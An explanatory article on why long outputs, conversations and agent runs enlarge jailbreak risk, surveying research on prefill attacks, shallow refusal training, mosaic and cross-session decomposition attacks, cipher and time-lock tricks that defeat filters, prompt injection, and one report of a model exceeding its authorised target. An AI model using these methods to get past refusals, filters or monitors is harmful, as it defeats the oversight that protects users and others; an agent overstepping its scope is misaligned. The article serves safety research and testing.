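# Long-horizon AI safety: why longer outputs open more routes to jailbreaks, and how to test for them

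## What is a jailbreak, and what does it mean for a model to work over a long horizon?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce content or take actions that its safety training should prevent. Usually, someone asks a chatbot for something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon, and words the request so that the chatbot answers when it would not have answered the plain question. A slight change in wording can be enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion put harmful requests to OpenAI's o1 in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as a sign of how poorly o1 coped with small changes of phrasing. The model should have refused, which means declining to carry out a request because it judges the request harmful.

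The horizon of a run is how long it lasts, in tokens, turns, actions or hours. An exchange with an early chatbot was short by any of these measures. Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, or work on software for hours with nobody watching. Researchers developed safety training and safety tests around short exchanges, and it is an open question whether these still work on long runs.

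### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the program reaches a limit.

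For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

From the second factor on, the model's own earlier tokens appear to the right of the bar with the prompt, so its output becomes part of its input. The model also cannot delete a token. It can write that the last paragraph was a mistake, but that paragraph stays in the text and continues to influence what follows.

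A refusal is a string of tokens, such as "I can't help with that", which training has made likely after certain prompts. There need not be a separate check that a request must pass before the model starts to write. A model can begin with a refusal and then drift into complying, or begin to comply and stop halfway. Each additional token is another chance for something to go wrong, though how fast the risk adds up depends on how the chances at different points are related.

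### Reasoning models, agents and compaction

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For example, suppose a question says that a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue, then asks how many golf balls are blue. A model can answer immediately, or it can first write that there are 8 golf balls and that half of 8 is 4. Originally, users had to prompt the model for these steps by showing it worked examples or adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model writes them without being asked because its developers trained it to.

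*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and returns a thought process T and an answer A. The survey also notes that most reasoning models do not differ noticeably in structure from ordinary chat models. Developers start from a chat model and train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For DeepSeek-R1, a widely studied Chinese reasoning model, the reward came largely from a simple program that checked the outcome, such as whether the final number was right. That kind of reward depends on A and hardly at all on the content of T. So the chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens produced by the ordinary loop, and it can become very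 long without anyone having trained its content for safety.

An agent is a model that acts through tools and uses the results to choose its next action. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, executes the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The trajectory is the whole sequence of messages, reasoning, actions and results in one run. Much of a typical trajectory is text that neither the user nor the model wrote, such as file contents, error messages and web pages.

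A model can only take in so much text at once, and a long run eventually exceeds that limit. Many systems handle this by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary so that the run can continue. The summary is then the model's only record of that part. Suppose a user wrote at the start that the agent must not touch a certain database, and the summary leaves this out. The instruction no longer affects the probabilities of later tokens, so the agent continues as if it had never received it.

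### The single-turn test

A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and the standard test of refusals lasts one turn. The tester compiles a fixed list of perhaps 200 harmful requests on topics such as weapons, fraud and malware. The tester sends each request in a new conversation, either unchanged or as part of an attack, and the model replies once. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels each reply safe or unsafe. If the judge labels 14 of the 200 replies unsafe, the attack success rate is 7%.

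That 7% depends on the whole test setup as well as the model. Language alone can change it. Ying and colleagues, whose work is summarised in a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues, found that attack success rates for DeepSeek models were on average 21.7% higher in English than in Chinese. The number of attempts matters too, since a tester who may try each request ten times and keep the worst reply will report a higher figure for the same model. With reasoning models, the result also depends on what the judge reads. Zhou and colleagues, cited in the same survey, observed that the thinking process is often less safe than the final answer. A judge who sees only the answer can then pass a run in which the model wrote out the harmful material in its reasoning before refusing. Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on who can see the chain of thought.

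The test is a fair imitation of real use for a chatbot that answers questions in a few paragraphs. It costs little to run, anyone can repeat it, and the results are easy to compare as long as the list, the budget and the judge stay the same. But each conversation starts empty and ends after one reply, so the test doesn't cover how a model behaves on the twentieth turn or in the third hour of tool use.

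### Four kinds of length

"Long" can refer to four different things here, and a finding about one of them need not carry over to the others.

The answer or the chain of thought can be long, in which case the model itself writes all of the additional text, sometimes unnecessarily. Wang, Liu and colleagues also report that Hashemi and colleagues found reasoning models generating up to 70 times as many tokens as a task required, and often doing worse than simpler models on straightforward questions.

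The input can be long, such as a contract, a book, or the source code of a large program. Other people wrote this text, and the model has all of it before producing its first token. A harmful request in the input is hard to notice because it may be one sentence in several hundred pages.

In a long conversation, both the user and the model add text. A user sees each reply before writing the next message, so an attacker can adjust their approach after every refusal. The model's earlier replies also remain in the text, including any in which it partly complied.

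A model can also work over a long horizon by taking a series of actions, which change things outside the text. A filter can catch a harmful answer before anyone reads it, but once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, detecting the harm in the transcript afterwards is not much help.

In practice these mix. Kumar and colleagues made a reasoning model's chain of thought much longer by changing only its input. They planted computationally demanding decoy problems in material the model would read.

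A collection of short tasks is also not the same as one long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Searching through ten million words of text doesn't qualify either, for the same reason. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they have tried. For safety purposes, a thousand separate problems still give a model a thousand chances to fail, but one failure can't set up the next.

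### Who causes the harm

Harm can start with a malicious user, a third party, or nobody in particular, and the right behaviour is different in each case.

When the user is malicious, the person typing wants the harmful result, and refusing is the right response.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's mail, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. The agent should ignore that instruction and finish the summary. Refusing the whole job would also be a failure, because the user has done nothing wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues use "prompt injection" broadly, for malicious instructions disguised as normal user input, and researchers often call the planted kind "indirect" to distinguish it from instructions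 that the user types directly.

Finally, a model can do harm when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a difficult or impossible task and checking whether it goes beyond its intended scope to succeed. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards of the public product. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That result comes from one evaluation, which OpenAI designed with a known incident in mind, so it is better evidence that developers can train away this particular behaviour than that the general problem is solved. Ordinary refusal training is of little help in such cases because the request is harmless, and the model would have to recognise the harm in a step it came up with itself.

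Wang, Liu and colleagues separate "inherent" risks from deliberate attacks, and they count compliance with a plainly worded harmful request as inherent, presumably because the user uses no trick. But someone who asks outright for malware is still a malicious user, so it seems more useful to sort risks by who wants the harm than by how they ask for it.

### How long current models work

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, and many people misread it. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability. To estimate it, METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six independent runs per task. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

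P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon lies at h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter.

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

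The figures have risen quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The tests contained few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on its existing tasks were unreliable.

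METR's newest measurement, dated November 20, 2026, appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and uses a revised set of tasks, some of them far longer than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of roughly one working week of human effort for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The human times behind the new figure are mostly estimates, so the horizon can't be stated more precisely than "about a week".

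This number may not apply to ordinary work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly harder for an AI than tasks that take 2. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A larger objection is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can check the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is an investor and commentator with a case to make, but *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable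 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported a gap in the same direction.

These numbers don't measure how long an agent actually runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week of human work might take an agent a day or two, or less. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task. Some runs are much longer. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. The newsletter had early access to the model and used over 20 billion tokens testing it. Its report is a tester's impression, not a measurement, and token counts are hard to convert into hours because they can include text that the model rereads at each step. At a thousand tokens a second, writing a billion new tokens would take more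 than eleven days. Even if only one token in a hundred were new, anyone judging whether the run was safe would have ten million tokens to review, the length of about eighty novels.

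## Why do longer outputs enlarge the space of jailbreaks?

A run of ten million tokens has ten million places where harmful text could begin. Several papers formalize the intuition that this makes long runs more dangerous than short ones. Their arguments rest on quite different assumptions, some of which are doubtful for real models.

### Counting strings

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L different strings of length L. Vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens are common, which gives 10^10 strings of two tokens and 10^100 strings of twenty. The number of harmful strings grows at least as fast, because a string that contains working instructions for a weapon still contains them whichever token comes next. Every harmful string therefore has V harmful continuations that are one token longer. Longer outputs also allow more routes to the same harm. For example, a model can refuse, change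 course and then give a complete recipe in two thousand tokens, but hardly in twenty.

Programs that sample text usually restrict the choice of tokens at each step, but this helps less than one might expect. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of top-k sampling, where the program picks only among the k most likely tokens. With k = 10, there are still 10^20 possible sequences for a 20-token reply, far too many to check.

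Longer outputs allow more harmful strings, but this alone doesn't make a harmful reply more likely, because the number of harmless strings grows too. Suppose a model chooses evenly among ten tokens at every step, and 10^18 of its 10^20 possible replies are harmful. The chance of a harmful reply is 1%. Now let the model write another 20 tokens, and suppose these never change whether a reply is harmful. The number of harmful replies grows by a factor of 10^20, to 10^38, but there are now 10^40 possible replies, so the risk is still 1%. Real models also don't choose evenly. Safety training mostly changes how likely each string is and leaves the set of possible strings as it was, so counting strings misses most of its effect.

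The number of possible replies matters more for testing. Lin and colleagues ask whether any harmful reply to a given prompt has a probability above a threshold under a given sampling method. A reply's probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so a fixed threshold would soon exclude every long reply. They therefore set the threshold relative to the typical probability of replies of the same length. Their search program, BOA, first draws ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores less likely replies, because safety-trained models tend to concentrate their refusals in the likely ones. Finding a harmful reply answers the question, but a search that finds none can't rule out harm among the replies it did not reach, and the number of those grows with every token.

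### The chance that something has appeared by step L

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a fixed set of "malicious" tokens, such as a secret password or words that violate the developer's policy. Let E_L be the event that at least one of them appears among the first L tokens. If a malicious token appears in the first 100 tokens of a run, it is also in the first 101, so P(E_L) can only stay the same or rise as L grows.

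This is true of every model, but only as a comparison between a run and its own earlier stages. A model trained to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning isn't necessarily riskier than one trained to write 500, because the training changes the probabilities at every step, including the first.

To say how fast the risk rises, Wu and colleagues add an assumption. As long as no malicious token has appeared, the next token is malicious with probability at least p. The chance of getting through one step safely is then at most 1 − p, the chance of getting through two is at most (1 − p)², and so on. After L steps,

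P(E_L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.001, the bound is 9.5% at 100 steps, 63% at 1,000 and 99.3% at 5,000. This model would fail in almost every long chain of thought, even though it might seem fairly safe to someone who tested only short replies.

The total risk depends on how large p is and whether it stays that large throughout the output. A language model usually gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, but some of these probabilities may be extremely small. If the risk is 10^−9 at every step, ten million tokens carry a total risk of about 1%. Top-k sampling can make the risk at a step exactly zero, because it excludes every token outside the k most likely. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to the sampling settings could drastically alter a model's vulnerability. The risk also probably varies from step to step, since a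 model is unlikely to write out a password halfway through a line of algebra.

The same reasoning works with turns in place of tokens. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in multi-turn conversations, also sets an upper limit: the chance of at least one unsafe reply in T turns is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. For 20 turns at 0.5% each, the limit is 10%, but the true figure can be far lower. If 1,000 conversations produce five unsafe replies at each of the 20 turns, 100 conversations contain a failure when a different five fail each time, but only five do when the same five fail every time. A tester who knows only the failure rate at each turn could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 about how many conversations fail. Wu and colleagues' assumption rules out the second case, because it requires conversations with no earlier failures to keep failing at the same rate.

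A malicious token does not always do damage. A refusal may name the thing the model declines to explain, and a crude word list would count that as a failure. Wu and colleagues note that the damage depends on the type of attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output. If the model copies the planted instruction into its reasoning but ignores it and finishes the user's task, E_L has occurred but the attack has failed. A leaked password or a set of harmful instructions, however, does damage as soon as an attacker can read it. Hiding the chain of thought removes much of this risk, but a harmful tool call made during hidden reasoning still takes effect. Wu and colleagues' results accordingly differed depending on whether the attacker could see the reasoning.

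### Opportunities instead of tokens

Token count is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to break a rule. Suppose a user tells an agent never to delete an email without asking. If the agent then writes 50,000 tokens but could delete an email at only two points, it has two chances to break the rule.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, call such moments safety-critical opportunities. Their subject is agents that overlook a safety rule from much earlier in the history. They define the hazard at opportunity k as the chance that a run which has been safe so far fails at that opportunity, given everything that has happened in the run. Suppose that this hazard is always at least εₖ. The chance that the run is still safe after n opportunities then satisfies

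P(safe after n) ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ) ≤ e^−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)

where the last step uses the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^−x. If the sum of the lower bounds grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. The run then fails sooner or later with probability 1. This is Shen and colleagues' Proposition 1. It doesn't require the opportunities to be independent, since each hazard already takes the whole history into account. With a constant ε, it reduces to the formula 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where n is the number of opportunities. An agent that gets two chances to delete an email, with a hazard of exactly 1% each time, has a total risk of 1.99%, however much it writes in between.

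A hazard above zero at every opportunity does not by itself make failure certain. Shen and colleagues give the example of hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 and leave the run with about a 29% chance of staying safe forever. If the hazard at the kth opportunity is instead 0.001/k², the sum approaches 0.001 × π²/6, or about 0.00164, so the total risk stays below 0.17% no matter how long the run lasts. The table compares this case with a constant hazard and an intermediate one.

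| Hazard at opportunity k | Risk after 100 | Risk after 1,000 | Risk after 5,000 | Risk if the run never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.001/k | 0.52% | 0.75% | 0.91% | 100% |
| 0.001/k² | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

In the middle row, the sum of 0.001/k is infinite, so the proposition makes eventual failure almost certain, but the risk would reach 50% only after about 10^300 opportunities. In the halving example, the sum is finite, yet 71% of runs fail. For a real deployment, the size of the sum over the opportunities the agent will actually have matters more than whether the full sum is infinite.

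The hazard can also drop to zero permanently. If an administrator removes the agent's permission to delete anything, further opportunities to delete carry no risk. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about runs that enter a state verified to be safe. They also treat a long context as something that may, but need not, raise the hazard.

### Whether the hazard really stays constant

The best evidence on how the hazard changes over time comes from ordinary task failures. Toby Ord had suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate. He withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of Gus Hamilton's new analysis of METR's data. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is e^−(t/λ)^κ. The scale λ sets how long an agent typically lasts. The hazard is constant if the shape κ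 is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. Every model had a κ below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had a κ of about 0.37.

Risk accumulates more slowly when the hazard falls in this way, but it keeps accumulating because (t/λ)^κ grows without limit. If a system has a 9.5% risk at 100 steps, a constant hazard gives a risk of 63% at 1,000 steps and 99.3% at 5,000. With κ = 0.6, the risks at those lengths are 33% and 65%.

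It is not clear how far this applies to safety as well as task completion. An agent may make fewer mistakes as it becomes familiar with a task, but that does little for safety if compaction has removed a safety rule from its input.

A falling average hazard can also mislead. Suppose that half of all runs can never fail, and that the other half have a constant hazard of 1% per opportunity. Just under half of all runs would fail within 500 opportunities, but projecting the initial average hazard of 0.5% would predict that 92% fail. The average falls steeply as the vulnerable runs fail and drop out, although no individual run becomes safer. An attacker who could tell which prompts lead to vulnerable runs would still succeed more than 99% of the time over 500 opportunities.

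Within a single run, the hazard depends on the text so far. An early theoretical paper, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α very small. But as text accumulates, the weight shifts toward whichever component would have been more likely to produce it. If β measures how sharply the two components differ, each sentence typical of the ill-behaved one multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

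(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model to within ε of the ill-behaved level, on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1. Their experiments with Llama models suggest that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Take α = e^−18, or about one in 66 million, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1. Four or five sentences would then suffice. Drawing n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β to the required length, which is less than one sentence for n = 100.

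This result concerns the length of the prompt, and it guarantees bad behaviour only in the model's next sentence. It bears on long outputs because a model's own words become part of its input. Wolf and colleagues show that well-behaved replies shift the weight back towards good behaviour. They estimate that an attacker working through conversation must write roughly 1.5 to 3 more sentences for each sentence of such a reply. In the theory, a long record of refusals therefore protects the model. Presumably the same effect helps the attacker once the model has started to comply. It is uncertain whether real models are mixtures of this kind. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components from an actual model, so they fine-tuned models as substitutes.

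### More steps are also more chances to stop

Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to recognise a harmful request. *RAPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason about safety, represents a difficult jailbreak as one harmful goal mixed with several harmless concepts. Each reasoning step addresses one of these. The paper's theorem is that safe reasoning must get longer as the mixture gets more complex. This is plausible because each extra step is another chance to reach the harmful goal. If each step picks at random from nine harmless concepts and one harmful goal, the probability of having reached the harmful goal is 41% after 5 steps and 88% after 20. After L steps it is 1 − 0.9^L, the same formula that described the accumulation of risk.

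Suppose that at each step the model has a 0.001 probability of failing and a 0.009 probability of recognising the problem and stopping for good. One of the two must eventually happen, and failure comes first in 0.001/(0.001 + 0.009), or 10%, of runs. The risk of failure therefore never exceeds 10%, however long the output is. This violates the assumption behind the constant-hazard bound, because the hazard is zero once a run has stopped for good. The protection is much weaker if the user can persuade the model to start again.

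Some evidence suggests that models could recover late in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn and inserted them partway through its output. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation improved as the output got longer. At the last token the model had written itself, harmful and harmless text remained hard to tell apart. So the information needed to stop may be available even when the model continues, although exposing it required inserting the tokens.

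*SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, provides some evidence against treating length itself as the danger. Responses that were longer and had longer sentences tended to have less risky final answers (correlation about −0.53). They also tended to have a lower density of risk in their reasoning (about −0.59), but this is harder to interpret because density can fall while the total amount of risky text rises. Neither correlation shows that lengthening a given response would make it safer.

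### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

A harmful run may have no identifiable point at which it goes wrong, although all of these calculations assume one. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects permitted pieces and assembles something forbidden. In their example, a user asks in three separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each has legitimate uses, but together they make a program for stealing passwords and a way to deliver it.

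In symbols, the forbidden text is w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are the pieces and S is the structure that combines them. A filter that checks each piece separately has no access to S. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the filter permits only two replies. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 questions. The attack requires a model that can produce the forbidden text internally and report its bits without error.

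The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of pieces being combined. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) works this out for agent skills, which are packages that give an agent additional capabilities. It counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of the capabilities, each at most once. A skill with three capabilities allows 15 such sequences. An agent with two such skills, which share no capabilities, has 1,956 possible sequences, and testing the skills separately covers only 30 of them. If every sequence in the combined system is safe, each skill is safe on its own, but skills that are safe on their own can still allow an unsafe sequence when combined.

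As with strings, a large number of combinations doesn't mean that many of them are harmful. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves only that a combination can be harmful even when none of its components can reach a forbidden result alone. This can happen if even one forbidden result requires two capabilities at once. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send them, while another can send email but can't access the records. Neither can leak the records unless the two are connected. Even an accurate list of what each agent can do alone would not reveal this risk.

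Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that mosaic attacks are seriously limited because the user has to know S. Being able to request single letters doesn't help someone who doesn't know which letters to request. This limitation protects a chatbot from an ignorant attacker more than it protects a long-running agent, because an agent can work out the structure of S itself while planning the task and then combine the pieces with its tools. A longer run produces more pieces and spreads them further apart, so a monitor that reads a few thousand tokens at a time is less likely to see the relevant ones together.

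Keeping a history helps only if the monitor can find the relevant parts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for those that seem to serve the same hidden goal, then judging them as a group. An attacker could spread these requests across several accounts or mix them with unrelated ones. Such attacks worked in the study's experiments, but the study could not measure how common they are in practice because that would require private usage logs.

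### Whether reading everything would be enough

Even a filter that reads the complete output may be unable to determine whether it is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues consider a user who tells the model to transform its answer, for instance by shifting every letter three places along the alphabet. If the user can decode the answer, releasing it is just as harmful as releasing the original. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. A filter that sees only the output, without information about which transformations the user can reverse, therefore cannot rule out that a text is harmful, and would have to block everything to be completely safe.

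The theorem assumes that the model can carry out any transformation it is given. Glukhov and colleagues thought that 2023 models often couldn't, but that adding a code interpreter would help. The theorem also concerns an all-or-nothing guarantee, and a filter can block some attacks without meeting it. For example, a cautious filter can block the obvious gibberish that a simple cipher produces, though it would also block some legitimate uses. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt as well as the reply, but such a filter would still be vulnerable to mosaic prompts.

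Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that a prompt filter can fail when the model it protects uses much more computation than the filter does. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A model that works on the puzzle for long enough can read the instruction, while a significantly faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The more computation a model uses for long reasoning, the more a filter needs to keep up. The proof relies on a specially constructed model, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues call contrived. It shows that no fast filter can work for every possible model, but it doesn't establish how well one might work for the models people actually use.

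Agents raise a further difficulty because they can run programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that starts a harmless program and runs a dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program finishes. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for all programs. If the agent's memory and running time have a fixed limit, an algorithm can always find the answer, but Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is still PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A monitor could still prevent the harm by stopping the agent whenever the outcome is uncertain, but it would also stop many harmless runs.

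### Which assumptions need measuring

Whether longer runs are more dangerous in practice depends on quantities that are assumed in the proofs. The most basic is the hazard late in a run, which is the chance that a model fails at a given opportunity if it has been safe until then. A single-turn test estimates the hazard only at the first opportunity. If a model fails on 7% of harmful requests in that test, its hazard at the fiftieth opportunity could be higher if a safety rule has dropped out of its summary, or close to zero if the vulnerable runs have already failed.

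To calculate total risk from hazards, a tester needs to know how many real opportunities for harm a run contains. Runs of the same length may contain two or two thousand. The tester also needs to know whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts and whether a model that has stopped later resumes. The risk from harmful text depends on who can read it and whether a tool acts on it. When harm builds up from separate pieces, the failure rate of individual steps doesn't measure it, so someone has to judge the run as a whole.

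These numbers are hard to estimate reliably from short runs. According to Ord, the Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as the curve METR uses. Yet the longest task an agent could complete with 99% reliability is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. Safety often requires more than 99% reliability, where the two curves disagree even more.

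## Does refusal training still protect a model in the middle of a long answer?

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its reply. If a reply begins harmfully anyway, the model tends to continue harmfully, and the protection that a single-turn test measures may be nearly gone a few dozen tokens later.

### Why the opening words matter so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) called this weakness shallow safety alignment. The paper compared chat models from Meta and Google with their base models, which have had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it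 continue. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who say this rarely go on to do what they were asked.

Safety training can therefore pass a standard test just by making such openings likely. If h₁ to hₙ are the tokens of a harmful reply to the prompt x, then

P(h₁, …, hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model never gives the harmful reply by itself, but anyone who can get h₁ into the reply also gets the rest.

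Real models are similar but less extreme. Qi and colleagues measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at each position in a harmful reply. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They also tested prefills, which are text placed at the start of a reply for the model to continue. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time with a prefill of five harmful tokens and 57.0% of the time with 40.

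The training data partly explains this. People who write example replies don't normally start explaining how to commit a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, hardly any harmful openings are left to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the size of the training updates. When a model trains on an example, the push towards the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If p is 0.2 for the first word of a refusal and 0.99 for a word near its end, the push is 80 times as strong at the first word. Lyu and colleagues prove that if p exceeds 1 − ε at every position after some point, the gradient of the model's predictions there is at most C√(2ε), where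 C limits how sensitive the model's raw scores are to its parameters. Training therefore leaves the later predictions close to those of the base model.

The assumption is too strong for real text. In measurements on two Llama models, p rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled closer to 0.5 than to 1. Lyu and colleagues treat this as support for a weaker version of their claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for the imbalance: an early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters that handle early positions receive training signal from many parts of the reply. But that would apply to any text, so it doesn't explain why refusals in particular are shallow.

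Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. This tendency keeps a long answer on topic, but it also leads a model to continue a harmful answer once it has started one.

### Harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* extends the prefill test to much longer openings. Strong models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model until it answered every request on four standard lists of harmful requests. Its answers averaged about 3,700 tokens. They then used the first part of each answer as a prefill for other models and searched the next 50 tokens those models wrote for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

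On AdvBench, one of the four lists, models that refused almost 100% of the plain requests refused less than 10% after a 25-token prefill. These models included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell somewhat more slowly, but it was below 25% with a 100-token prefill and roughly 0 to 15% with longer ones.

These figures are refusal rates within a short window, and a model could still refuse later. If a model had an independent 10% chance of refusing in every 50-token window, it would write another 2,000 tokens without refusing only 1.5% of the time. With a 1% chance per window, it would do so 67% of the time. Google's Gemma-2-9B refused in 0 to 1.3% of cases after a 500-token prefill, so later refusals probably would not have helped it much. The keyword search could also miss cases where a model switched to harmless content without saying it was refusing.

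### Training models to recover

One remedy is to train models on replies that start with harmful content and then turn into a refusal. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 harmful requests. Half of the time the training reply was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Attacks that prefilled the first 40 tokens of Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply succeeded 57.0% of the time before this training and 4.5% after it. The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

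This protection weakens beyond the depths used in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, models trained for deeper refusal refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Further training can also easily undo the protection by accident. Fifty steps on harmless instructions reduced one such model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

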